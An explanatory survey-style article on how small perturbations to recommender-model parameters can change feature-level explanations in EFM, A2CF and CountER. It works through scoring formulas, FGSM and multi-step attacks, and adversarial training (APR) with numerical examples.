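# Manipulating feature-level explanations in recommender systems by perturbing model parameters

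## Feature explanations, model parameters and attacks

A feature-level explanation is a reason for a recommendation that consists of one or more product features (some papers say "aspects"). For example, an online shop might recommend a phone to a shopper and give "battery" as the reason. *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2014) presented an early system that produces such explanations from customer reviews. In its online experiments, detailed explanations gave recommendations more influence over what people bought, which is also a motive for tampering with the explanations. The shop's software works out its reasons partly from parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who changes those parameters may therefore change the reason without changing the phone, its reviews or the shopper.

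### What a recommender computes

A recommender system uses data about users, items and the interactions between them, such as purchases, ratings and reviews, to predict how much each user will like each item. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into prediction, ranking and explanation. The prediction stage may leave thousands of candidates, and the ranking stage cuts them to a few or a few tens. The explanation stage then attaches a reason to each remaining item. Some recommenders produce the reason as part of the ranking, while others need a separate program to work it out afterwards.

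The final list is the top-K list, where K is the number of items it contains. With K = 5, the simplest systems show the shopper the five phones with the highest scores. A real shop may reorder the list for variety or business reasons.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, the paper that introduced a method known as CountER, write the score of item $v$ for user $u$ in a form that comes to

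$$s_{u,v} = f(X_u, Y_v \mid \Theta)$$

Here $X_u$ and $Y_v$ are input data. $X_u$ is a row of numbers describing what the user cares about, and $Y_v$ is a row describing how well the item performs. $\Theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that the model learns in training. Even a small model has a great many parameters. One layer of the network in the CountER paper turns 512 numbers into 256, so it has 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights.

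A new review changes the input data but does not affect $\Theta$ until the next training run. A parameter perturbation $\Delta$ replaces $\Theta$ with $\Theta + \Delta$ without changing any reviews.

### From reviews to feature scores

The numbers in $X$ and $Y$ are derived from review text. Software first extracts triples of feature, opinion and sentiment from each review. *Boost Phrase-level Polarity Labelling with Review-level Sentiment Classification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a five-star Amazon review of an iPhone 5. The buyer called the service "excellent" and the phone quality "perfect", which yields (service, excellent, positive) and (phone quality, perfect, positive). The first triple describes the seller's service, not the phone.

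The sentiment of an opinion word can depend on the feature it describes. "High" is praise when applied to "quality" but a complaint when applied to "noise". Sentires, the extraction tool behind the recommenders in this literature, therefore stores each opinion word with its feature and sentiment, as in "battery life-short-negative", one of the phone examples on the tool's Rutgers University page. Earlier methods identified the sentiment correctly about 70 to 80% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues raised that to as much as 89%. The extracted data thus contains some errors even without an attack.

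Counts of these triples fill two tables. The user–feature matrix $X$ has a row for each user and a column for each feature:

$$X_{u,f} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \text{ never mentions } f \\ 1 + (N-1)\left(\dfrac{2}{1+e^{-t_{u,f}}} - 1\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$N$ is the top of the rating scale, usually 5, and $t_{u,f}$ is the number of times the user has mentioned the feature. For a shopper who has mentioned batteries three times, $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, the bracketed term is 0.905, and the entry is 1 + 4 × 0.905 = 4.62. A single mention already gives 2.85, and ten give almost exactly 5, so the first few mentions raise the entry most. Praise and complaints count equally because $X$ records attention, not satisfaction. The Chinese-language thesis *Explainable Recommendation* (2017) justifies using mention counts on the grounds that people generally mention a feature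 more often if they care about it.

The item–feature matrix $Y$ does take sentiment into account:

$$Y_{v,f} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if no review of } v \text{ mentions } f \\ 1 + \dfrac{N-1}{1+e^{-t_{v,f}\, s_{v,f}}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_{v,f}$ is the number of times the item's reviews mention the feature, and $s_{v,f}$ is the average sentiment of those mentions, with +1 for a favourable mention and −1 for an unfavourable one. Suppose reviewers mention a phone's battery four times, three times favourably and once unfavourably. The average is 0.5, the product $t \cdot s$ is 2, and the entry is 1 + 4/(1 + $e^{-2}$) = 4.52.

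The formula produces some odd scores. The product $t \cdot s$ is the number of favourable mentions minus the number of unfavourable ones, so a battery praised 51 times and criticised 49 times also scores 4.52. A battery that every reviewer criticises scores a little over 1, while one that nobody has reviewed scores 0. Even so, the construction became standard. *Explainable Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) uses it, as does *Stability of Explainable Recommendation* (Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra, 2023), which perturbs the parameters of three recommenders to examine the effect on their explanations.

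### How "screen" becomes the reason

Tan and colleagues give a toy example with three features. The recommender multiplies how much the user cares about each feature by how well Phone A performs on it, and adds up the results.

| Feature | User's interest | Phone A's performance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4.0 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Battery | 5.0 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Price | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9 |

The total, 4.0×4.5 + 5.0×3.0 + 3.0×3.0 = 42, puts Phone A at the top of the list. A matching-based explainer picks the feature with the largest product, so it gives "screen" as the reason.

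Tan and colleagues mean this as a criticism. Phone A has the worst screen in the example, so its screen can hardly be why it ranked above the others. CountER looks for the smallest worsening of the phone that would remove it from the list, and picks "battery". Both methods use the same scores and differ only in the rule for choosing a reason, so there is some room for argument about what the correct explanation was in the first place.

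The numbers in the table are all data, so the example has no parameters yet. Suppose the recommender also multiplies each feature's product by a learned weight, and all three weights are 1 after training. An attacker then lowers the screen weight to 0.9 and raises the battery weight to 1.1. Screen now contributes 16.2 and battery 16.5, so the matching rule's explanation changes from "screen" to "battery". The phone's total falls only from 42 to 41.7, so it could easily keep its place in the ranking. Real recommenders are much more complex, but they have the same weakness. When two features are nearly tied, a small change to the parameters can change which one the shopper sees.

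### Attacks on the parameters

To compare attacks fairly, researchers need to measure the size of each change. They usually use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the change's squared entries. For the change above, (−0.1, +0.1, 0), the norm is √0.02, or about 0.14. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that a test allows, so a budget of 0.15 would permit this change. A norm is hard to interpret without the number of parameters it covers. If a perturbation of norm 1 is spread evenly over 131,072 weights, each weight moves by less than 0.003.

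The direction of a change matters as well as its size, and an attacker can use the loss to find a harmful direction. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training reduces it. In the CountER paper's network, each score lies between 0 and 1, and each item the user interacted with adds −log(score) to the loss, so a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

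The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, but an attacker can move them along it instead. One such step, scaled to the budget, is a fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbation. Researchers often compare it with random noise of the same size to separate the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of perturbing the parameters at all.

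Computing this gradient requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* contrasts this with gray-box attacks, where the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, and black-box attacks, where the attacker knows almost nothing. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists an attacker's capabilities separately from their knowledge. This distinction matters in practice for parameter perturbations, because someone may be able to read a model's parameters without being able to overwrite the copy that a shop is running. Perturbing that copy with FGSM requires both abilities, whereas adding random noise requires only the ability to overwrite it.

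Parameter perturbation also does not fit neatly into the usual classification of attacks by timing. Ge and colleagues distinguish poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data before the model learns from it, from evasive attacks, which happen after training and do not change the model. Parameter perturbation changes the model after training.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack does general damage. In *Robust Explainable Recommendation*, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2024) imagine a saboteur who corrupts the explanations a medicine recommender gives doctors, so that they misdiagnose patients. A targeted attack seeks a specific outcome. Their 2023 paper describes a phone maker that manipulates the battery or screen scores of its own phone until the phone seems to suit the shopper. That phone is the target item, the one the attacker wants users to see or choose.

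A plain FGSM perturbation is untargeted. It raises the recommender's overall loss without singling out any feature or item. The phone maker would need a different objective, one that improves as the chosen phone's explanation moves closer to what the shopper likes.

### Scoring the recommendations and the reasons

Tests of these attacks measure the ranking and the explanations separately. The ranking measure is usually NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when relevant items are near the top. In its simplest form, a relevant item in position $p$ scores $1/\log_2(p+1)$, and the sum of these scores is divided by the highest sum any ordering could give. If a shopper likes only the first and fourth of five listed phones, the sum is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best ordering puts those two phones first and second, which gives 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.43/1.63, or 0.88.

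For explanations, the standard is what the user later wrote. Tan and colleagues take every feature that the user mentioned favourably in a review of the item and compare these with the features in the explanation. Precision is the share of displayed features that the user praised. Recall is the share of praised features that the explanation displayed. Explanation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

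$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the shop displays battery, price, size, colour and camera, and the buyer's review praises the battery and the screen, then precision is 1/5, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.29. If the review praised only the battery, F1 would be 0.33, the highest score any five displayed features could get. Low values are therefore normal in this literature, and a drop from the model's initial score is more informative than the score itself.

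Scoring explanations against reviews is imprecise. Ge and colleagues point out that an explanation usually has no absolute right answer, which is why so many papers use reviews instead. If a buyer loved the camera but never wrote about it, an explanation that names "camera" counts as a mistake. F1 also doesn't measure whether a feature drove the recommendation, and Tan and colleagues devised separate tests for that.

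F1 is also limited as a measure of attacks, because a drop in F1 is good evidence that an attack damaged the explanation but very weak evidence that the attacker controlled the result. Suppose an attack on the five-feature explanation above replaces "battery" with "speaker". F1 drops from 0.29 to zero whether the attacker chose "speaker" or the word appeared by accident. If the attack replaces "colour" with "speaker" instead, F1 stays at 0.29 because the buyer praised neither feature, even if "speaker" is exactly the word the attacker wanted.

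Studies of recommenders therefore need to answer three separate questions. The first is whether small changes to the parameters damage explanations, and whether they do more damage than random noise of the same size. The second is whether an attacker can steer an explanation toward chosen features, and through it steer a shopper toward a target item. The third is who could get enough access to a working recommender to make such changes.

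## Three recommenders and the parameters behind their explanations, 2014 to 2021

Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra ran their 2023 attacks on three recommenders: the Explicit Factor Model (EFM, 2014), Attribute-Aware Collaborative Filtering (A2CF, 2020) and CountER (2021). Each takes the review tables $X$ and $Y$ as input and displays a few feature names as the reason for a recommendation. They use their parameters quite differently to select those features, so a perturbation that changes one model's explanation may not change another's.

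### Explicit Factor Model (EFM)

EFM builds on matrix factorisation, a standard way to predict ratings. A shop's rating table $A$ has a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are blank. Matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a short list of numbers called factors. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's factors by the item's corresponding factor and adds up the products. The predictions are usually good, but the factors have no names, so they can't be used to explain to a shopper why a prediction is high.

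*Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* proposed tying some of the factors to named product features. The equations appear in *Explainable Recommendation*, the later thesis of that paper's first author:

$$X \approx U_1V^{T}, \qquad Y \approx U_2V^{T}, \qquad A \approx U_1U_2^{T} + H_1H_2^{T}$$

$U_1$ has a row of explicit factors for each user, $U_2$ has one for each item, and $V$ has one for each feature. $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain hidden factors for users and items. The hidden factors cover whatever affects ratings but never turned up among the extracted features. Training chooses all five tables together by minimising

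$$\|U_1U_2^{T} + H_1H_2^{T} - A\|^2 + \lambda_x\|U_1V^{T} - X\|^2 + \lambda_y\|U_2V^{T} - Y\|^2$$

plus a penalty on large factors, with no factor allowed below zero. The constants $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set how much the fit to the review tables counts relative to the fit to the ratings. Since $U_1$ appears in the errors for both $A$ and $X$, a user's explicit factors have to account for the ratings they gave and the features they wrote about. With no explicit factors at all, EFM becomes ordinary matrix factorisation.

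After training, the products of these tables give complete predicted versions of the data, $\hat X$, $\hat Y$ and $\hat A$. EFM then ranks item $v$ for user $u$ by

$$R_{u,v} = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{f \in C_u}\hat X_{u,f}\,\hat Y_{v,f}}{kN} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat A_{u,v}$$

$C_u$ is the set of $k$ features with the highest predicted interest for that user, and $N$ is still the maximum rating. The thesis uses only $k$ features because shoppers seldom consider a hundred. If the scores for the shopper and Phone A in the earlier example are EFM's predictions and $k = 2$, the set contains battery and screen, and the feature term is (15 + 18)/(2 × 5) = 3.3. With a predicted rating of 4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the ranking score is 3.65.

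EFM displays the feature in $C_u$ with the highest $\hat Y_{v,f}$, but only if that score exceeds a threshold. The shopper sees a sentence such as "You might be interested in screen, on which this product performs well." EFM can also advise against an item, naming the lowest-scoring feature in $C_u$. The features in $C_u$ depend on the user's interest, but EFM chooses among them using only the item's scores. Phone A scores 4.5 on screen and 3.0 on battery, so the explanation is "screen". With $k = 1$, only battery would be eligible, and a threshold of 3.5 would then leave Phone A with no explanation.

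Only a short calculation therefore separates the parameters from the displayed feature. Suppose there are two explicit factors, the phone's row in $U_2$ is (2.0, 1.0), and the screen's row in $V$ is (1.5, 1.0). The screen then scores 2.0 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 4.0. The battery's row is (1.0, 1.9), so it scores 3.9 and EFM displays "screen". If an attacker raises the battery's first factor from 1.0 to 1.1, its score rises to 4.1 and EFM displays "battery" instead, provided both features stay in $C_u$.

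The change above to $V$ leaves every predicted rating as it was, because $V$ does not appear in the formula for $\hat A$, and affects the ranking only through the feature term. However, all users and items share $V$, so the change also affects the battery score of every other phone with a nonzero first factor. Changing the phone's own row in $U_2$ leaves other phones' scores alone but shifts the phone's predicted ratings along with its feature scores. $V$ also has fewer entries. In the thesis's experiment on Yelp reviews, the model used 96 extracted features and 100 factors in total, so $V$ had at most 9,600 entries, while $U_2$, with 11,537 businesses, could have had more than a million.

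Software can add steps to this path. ROSE's *Source code for cornac.explainer.exp_efm_mod*, a modified EFM explainer, computes the same products from $U_1$, $U_2$ and $V$, then rescales each row of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 5. By default, it takes the user's top three features and displays those on which the item scores at least 3.0. Suppose a phone's raw scores run from 2.0 to 4.5 and its camera scores 3.5. The rescaled camera score is 5 × 1.5/2.5 = 3.0, which just meets the threshold. If a perturbation raises the phone's highest raw score from 4.5 to 4.6, the rescaled camera score falls to 2.88 and the camera disappears from the explanation, although its raw score has not changed.

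The sources disagree about how EFM finds its parameters, which affects how one can attack it. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra describe EFM as having a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the best parameters directly, and for that reason they tested it only with random noise. *Explainable Recommendation* states that no closed-form solution exists. It gives a training procedure that updates one table at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the values settle. The derivation of those updates includes the gradient for $U_1$. An attacker with white-box access could compute that gradient too, so the lack of an FGSM test on EFM reflects the choice of experiment and is not evidence of whether the model would resist such an attack.

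### Attribute-Aware Collaborative Filtering (A2CF)

In *Try This Instead*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) designed A2CF to recommend substitutes. For example, when a shopper is looking at one phone, A2CF suggests another that may suit them better. Comparing the two phones requires scores for features that the shopper or the reviewers may never have mentioned, so A2CF first fills in the missing scores in $X$ and $Y$.

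Each user, item and feature has an embedding, a row of learned numbers (64 of them in the main experiments). To estimate how much a user cares about batteries, A2CF joins the user's embedding to the battery's and passes the result through a residual network. Each layer of this network computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. "Residual" means that the layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. A final set of weights reduces the output to one number $r$, and the model squeezes $r$ into the range from 1 to $N$:

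$$\hat X_{u,f} = \frac{N e^{2r} + 1}{e^{2r} + 1}$$

A second network with its own weights estimates the item scores $\hat Y$ in the same way. Both networks use the same feature embeddings, so changing the battery embedding affects the estimates of both how much each user cares about batteries and how good each phone's battery is.

Because of the squeezing step, a perturbation of a given size tends to change middling scores the most. With $N = 5$, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the score from 3.0 to 3.2, while raising $r$ from 2.0 to 2.1 moves it only from 4.93 to 4.94.

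Training fits the estimates to the nonzero entries of $X$ and $Y$. A2CF uses the estimates only where the tables have a zero, and keeps every entry that came from reviews. If reviewers have discussed a phone's battery, perturbing the parameters cannot change its battery score. In practice, A2CF has to estimate most of the entries. The cellphone dataset has 2,178 features but only about 2.5 reviews per user, too few to cover more than a small fraction of the features.

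The model also uses the completed tables to rank items. For each candidate item, it multiplies the user's interest in each feature by the item's score for that feature, then uses the products as weights in a sum of the feature embeddings. It combines this sum with the user and item embeddings to score how well the item suits the user. A second score measures how well the item can replace the one on screen, and the model ranks items by a weighted average of the two scores.

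For the explanation, A2CF computes each feature's advantage over the browsed item $q$:

$$g_f = \tilde X_{u,f}\,(\tilde Y_{v,f} - \tilde Y_{q,f})$$

The tildes mark the completed tables. A2CF displays the few features with the largest values, usually fewer than five, and calls each one "better" if $g_f$ is positive and "comparable" otherwise. Suppose a shopper is browsing a phone that scores 4.8 on screen, 2.0 on battery and 3.0 on price, and A2CF recommends Phone A. The advantages are 4.0 × (4.5 − 4.8) = −1.2 for screen, 5.0 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 5.0 for battery, and zero for price, so the explanation lists a "better battery".

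Later experiments removed A2CF's comparison between items. Tan and colleagues did this so that the model could explain any recommendation, and they chose the displayed feature by the matching rule, which gives "screen" for Phone A. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra made the same change, then perturbed the user, item and feature embeddings and the weights that produce the matching score. Their results therefore apply to A2CF's way of completing tables, and apply less to the comparative explanations it was built to give.

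Two details of the design could shield A2CF's explanations. First, Chen and colleagues compute the completed tables before they train the ranking part. If a shop stores those tables and an attacker later changes the embeddings, the ranking changes at once, but the feature scores stay the same until someone recomputes the tables. Second, in their experiments, Tan and colleagues let A2CF name only features that the user had already mentioned. The user's interest in those features comes from data, so a perturbation could change the product of user interest and item score only where reviewers had left the item score blank. Both points follow from the published design, and a program that used the network's estimates everywhere would lose the protection.

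### Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation (CountER)

CountER's neural network takes a user's row of $X$ and an item's row of $Y$ straight from the reviews, with no learned feature scores. It joins the two rows in a fusion layer and passes the result through fully connected layers with 512, 256 and 1 outputs. For each item a user interacted with, Tan and colleagues also train the network on two sampled items the user did not interact with. They then fix the parameters and run a separate search for explanations. The search works with any recommender whose input includes $X$ and $Y$.

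In the phone example, lowering Phone A's battery score from 3 to 2.1 is enough to remove it from the list. The shopper's interest in batteries is 5.0, so the phone's total drops by 5.0 × 0.9 = 4.5, from 42 to 37.5. The same 4.5-point drop would require lowering the screen score alone by 1.125 or the price score alone by 1.5. CountER picks the battery because it needs the smallest change.

In general, CountER looks for a vector $\delta$ of changes to the item's feature scores, each zero or negative, that solves

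$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad s_{u,v}(\delta) \le s_{u,K+1}$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared changes, $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of features changed, and $s_{u,v}(\delta)$ is the item's score after the changes. This score must fall below $s_{u,K+1}$, the score of the item just outside the list. The features with nonzero changes make up the explanation.

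The count term keeps the explanation short. Without it, worsening all three features slightly gives the lowest objective value for removing 4.5 points from Phone A, 0.41, compared with 0.81 for worsening the battery alone. With $\gamma = 1$, the values become 3.41 and 1.81, so the battery alone becomes the explanation.

A computer cannot easily minimise a count by following gradients, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all. Tan and colleagues therefore replace it with $\|\delta\|_1$, the sum of the absolute changes, and turn the constraint into a penalty:

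$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\|\delta\|_1 + \lambda\max\bigl(0,\; \alpha + s_{u,v}(\delta) - s_{u,K+1}\bigr)$$

The last term is a hinge loss, which is zero when the item's score is at least $\alpha$ below that of the item outside the list and grows linearly above that point. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$. If the outside item scores 0.70, a recommended item at 0.90 incurs a penalty of 100 × 0.4 = 40, which falls to zero when its score drops to 0.50.

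The relaxed problem can have a different solution. For Phone A, with $\gamma = 1$ and the same 4.5 points to remove, the optimal solution lowers battery by 0.55, screen by 0.34 and price by 0.13, so all three features enter the explanation. A version of CountER for single-feature explanations avoids this by allowing only one score to change. Relaxation also removes the guarantee that the item leaves the list, so the program checks afterwards and gives no explanation if the item is still there.

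Tan and colleagues also tested a version of CountER with a mask that limits explanations to features the user has mentioned in earlier reviews. People tend to write about the same features repeatedly, and EFM and A2CF also chose from those features, so the mask made the comparison fairer. It also made the search harder. On Amazon electronics, CountER found a multi-feature explanation for 98.0% of recommended items without the mask and 81.8% with it. On Yelp, the figures were 86.4% and 79.3%. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra used the masked version in their attack test. The mask comes from the review data, so an attacker who perturbs the model parameters could only swap one feature the user has written about for another.

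### From a parameter change to a different reason

In EFM and A2CF, the explainer picks a feature using scores computed from the model's parameters, except for the scores that A2CF keeps from reviews. In CountER, all of the actual item's scores come from data, so perturbing the parameters changes the explanation indirectly, by changing how strongly each feature affects the recommender's output.

In the weighted phone example, lowering the screen weight to 0.9 and raising the battery weight to 1.1 changed the matching rule's explanation from "screen" to "battery". CountER's explanation depends on how many points the phone loses when a feature gets worse by one unit. These losses are 4.0 for screen, 5.0 for battery and 3.0 for price before the change, and 3.6, 5.5 and 3.0 after it. Battery remains the most sensitive feature, so CountER's single-feature explanation is still "battery". To change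 it, the attacker has to raise the screen weight relative to the battery weight. With a screen weight of 1.12 and a battery weight of 0.88, the losses are 4.48 and 4.40, and CountER switches to "screen". The matching rule gives "screen" both before and after that change.

A perturbation can also change CountER's explanation by changing the score of the item just outside the list. Suppose that item, another phone, falls from 37.5 to 33 while Phone A's score and sensitivities stay the same. Phone A now has to lose 9 points instead of 4.5 to drop out of the list. Under the exact objective with $\gamma = 1$, changing the battery alone gives a value of 4.24, but splitting the change between battery and screen gives a lower value of 3.98, so the explanation grows from "battery" to "battery and screen". If the perturbation instead pushes Phone A out of the list, there is no recommendation to explain.

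The models also differ in what an FGSM perturbation targets, because their losses measure different errors. The training objectives of EFM and A2CF include errors in the feature scores, so a step that raises the whole objective directly targets the scores used in the explanation. The loss of CountER's recommender is based only on which items users interacted with, so when Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra perturbed all the hidden layers of that network, any damage to its explanations was a side effect of attacking its recommendations.

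## Adversarial noise in recommender parameters, 2018 to 2024

The method Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra used on EFM, A2CF and CountER comes from earlier work on recommenders that give no explanations, which borrowed it from image recognition. A small, calculated change to a photograph of a panda, barely visible to a person, can make an image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. In *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, He, He and colleagues (2018) asked whether recommenders have a similar weakness.

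He and colleagues could not copy the image method directly, because pixels are continuous and most recommender data is discrete. If a record shows that user 17 bought phone 42, changing 17 to 18 replaces one shopper with another, who may like different phones. Clicks are also discrete, since each is either 0 or 1. The team therefore left the data alone and perturbed the embeddings, which can change by any small amount.

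### Finding the most harmful direction

He and colleagues tested matrix factorisation, the model that EFM extends. It scores item $i$ for user $u$ as $s_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i$, where $p_u$ and $q_i$ are their embeddings. They trained the model with Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a method for data that records what people chose but not how much they liked it. BPR compares an item $i$ that the user chose with an item $j$ that the user did not choose:

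$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_{u,i} - s_{u,j}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss falls as the chosen item's lead in score grows. Suppose a shopper's embedding is (2, 1), the embedding of the phone they bought is (1.0, 1.0), and that of another phone is (0.4, 1.8). The phones score 3.0 and 2.6, so the bought phone leads by 0.4 and the loss is 0.51.

An attacker wants the perturbation $\Delta$, of length at most ε, that raises this loss the most. He and colleagues could not solve that problem exactly, so they replaced the loss near the current parameters with a straight-line approximation. If $g$ is the gradient and $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and $\Delta$, then

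$$L(\Theta+\Delta) \approx L(\Theta) + g\cdot\Delta = L(\Theta) + \|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\varphi$$

The last term is largest when $\Delta$ uses the whole budget and points along the gradient, which makes $\cos\varphi = 1$. This gives the FGSM perturbation and the approximate rise in the loss:

$$\Delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad L(\Theta+\Delta) - L(\Theta) \approx \varepsilon\|g\|$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), originally developed for images, keeps only the sign of each entry of $g$. The recommender version also keeps the entries' relative sizes, but most papers still call it FGSM.

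For the shopper's embedding, the gradient is $-(1-\sigma(0.4))(q_i - q_j)$. Since $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60, this comes to −0.40 × (0.6, −0.8) = (−0.24, 0.32), with a norm of 0.40. With a budget of 0.5, the perturbation is

$$\Delta = 0.5 \times \frac{(-0.24,\ 0.32)}{0.40} = (-0.3,\ 0.4)$$

The shopper's embedding becomes (1.7, 1.4). The bought phone now scores 3.1 and the other phone 3.2, so the other phone now ranks higher. The loss rises by 0.23, slightly more than the 0.20 predicted by the straight-line approximation, because the loss curves upward. A full attack would also perturb the embeddings of the two phones.

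### Why random noise does much less damage

A step of the same length in another direction can leave the gap between this pair's scores unchanged. If the attacker instead moves the shopper's embedding by (0.4, 0.3), perpendicular to the gradient, the scores become 3.7 and 3.3, and the bought phone still leads by 0.4.

A random step in many dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to the gradient, which is seldom true in two dimensions. The squared components of a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. If one axis runs along the gradient, the component along it is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt d$. For an embedding of 64 numbers, this is one eighth. A random step of length 0.5 would typically move the bought phone's lead by about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the FGSM step, and would be as likely to widen the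 lead as to narrow it. For the layer of 131,072 weights in CountER's network, the typical component along the gradient is 1/362 of the step's length.

The difference grows when an attacker perturbs many embeddings at once, because the small random effects partly cancel while the FGSM effects add up. He et al. tested this on Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins from a location-based social network. With ε = 0.4, random noise lowered NDCG by 1.6% and adversarial noise lowered it by 21.2%, about 13 times as much.

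This ratio depends on the budget. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) reports losses at ε = 1 of about 10% for random noise and 55% for adversarial noise, a ratio of five or six. These figures fit well with a simple approximation, in which random noise raises the loss only through the curvature of the loss surface, an effect that grows with the square of the noise's length. Raising ε from 0.4 to 1 multiplies the length by 2.5 and its square by 6.25, which would take a 1.6% loss to 10%. The FGSM effect grows in proportion to length, which would take 21.2% to 53%. Two budgets are too few to establish the pattern, but they show why a single ratio such as "13 times" does not describe a model's vulnerability in general.

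The budgets are also larger than they look, because He et al. applied the limit to each embedding separately, not to all the parameters together. Gowalla has 54,156 users and 52,400 items, so if every embedding moves by 0.4, the norm of the whole change is 0.4 × √106,556, or about 131. A later test with a budget of 0.4 for an entire network layer would use a far smaller perturbation.

He and colleagues also found that NDCG on Gowalla fell by 55.4% at ε = 1, while the accuracy of the model's pairwise comparisons on training data fell by only 5.1%. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had learned details of the training data that do not help with new choices. Part of the difference probably comes from the measures, because a pairwise comparison sets a chosen item against one other item, whereas NDCG depends on that item's rank among all items. An item that loses to just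 5% of Gowalla's catalogue ranks below about 2,600 others, far outside the top 100 that the test counted.

### Adversarial Personalized Ranking

To make the model less sensitive, He and colleagues trained it on perturbed parameters. Their method, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), has the objective

$$\min_\Theta\;\Bigl[\,L(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\Theta+\Delta)\Bigr]$$

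This is a minimax problem. The inner maximization searches for the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimization searches for parameters that still perform well under it. The constant $\lambda$ weights the perturbed loss. Training starts with 1,000 ordinary passes through the data. Each later step draws a user, a chosen item and an unchosen item, computes the FGSM perturbation for them, and updates the parameters to lower both losses while holding that perturbation fixed. He and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

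They then attacked the ordinary and adversarially trained models with FGSM perturbations of three sizes. The table shows the fall in NDCG on Gowalla, Yelp business reviews, and data from the image-sharing site Pinterest.

| Dataset | Training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | BPR | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |
| Gowalla | APR | 2.9% | 13.2% | 29.2% |
| Yelp | BPR | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
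| Yelp | APR | 4.7% | 12.5% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | BPR | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| Pinterest | APR | 2.6% | 7.2% | 23.4% |

APR reduced the damage in every case, but an attack with a budget of 2 still lowered the adversarially trained models' NDCG by 23% to 31%. The models had been trained against this same attack, so the table gives little information about other attacks.

APR also improved the unperturbed recommendations. On Yelp, the best NDCG rose from 0.0420 to 0.0470. The average gain across all datasets and measures was 11.2%. Models with longer embeddings benefited more, and an APR model with embeddings of 32 numbers beat an ordinary one with 64 on all three datasets. He et al. concluded that large models overfit more easily and so gain more from the extra constraint.

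Some of the robustness in the table may simply come from longer embeddings. He and colleagues found that APR increases embedding length, which makes a perturbation of fixed length relatively smaller. For example, doubling every number in every embedding would quadruple all scores and leave every ranking unchanged, but it would halve the relative size of a perturbation of length 0.5. He and colleagues point out that such scaling could not improve accuracy, so it cannot explain APR's better recommendations. It could still explain part of the smaller losses under attack.

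Other researchers soon adopted the technique. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) lists models that add adversarial noise to other learned parameters, including one that perturbs a network's hidden layers and controls the amount of noise in each part separately. By 2020, researchers had applied the method to the kind of network that CountER uses. In 2024, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra adapted adversarial training to the item–feature matrix $Y$.

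### Attacks with several steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, but the best direction changes as the parameters move. In matrix factorisation, the gradient for a user's embedding depends on the item embeddings, and vice versa. Anelli and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient before each one. They used two versions of this attack from image research: the basic iterative method, which starts from the trained parameters, and projected gradient descent, which first adds a random perturbation.

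They tested both on listening records from the music site LastFM, with 2,847 users and 33,164 items. The ordinary BPR model had an NDCG of 0.2033 for top-10 lists. One FGSM step with ε = 0.5 lowered this to 0.1216, and 25 steps of projected gradient descent lowered it to 0.0080, about the level of random recommendations. The two multi-step methods gave similar results overall, so the random start made little difference.

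Twenty-five steps reduced NDCG by 0.1953, about 2.4 times the 0.0817 lost after one step. Anelli and colleagues describe the effect as about 15 times as strong because they compare the NDCG that remained, which was 0.1216 after one step and 0.0080 after 25. Since NDCG was then already close to its minimum, further steps could reduce it only slightly.

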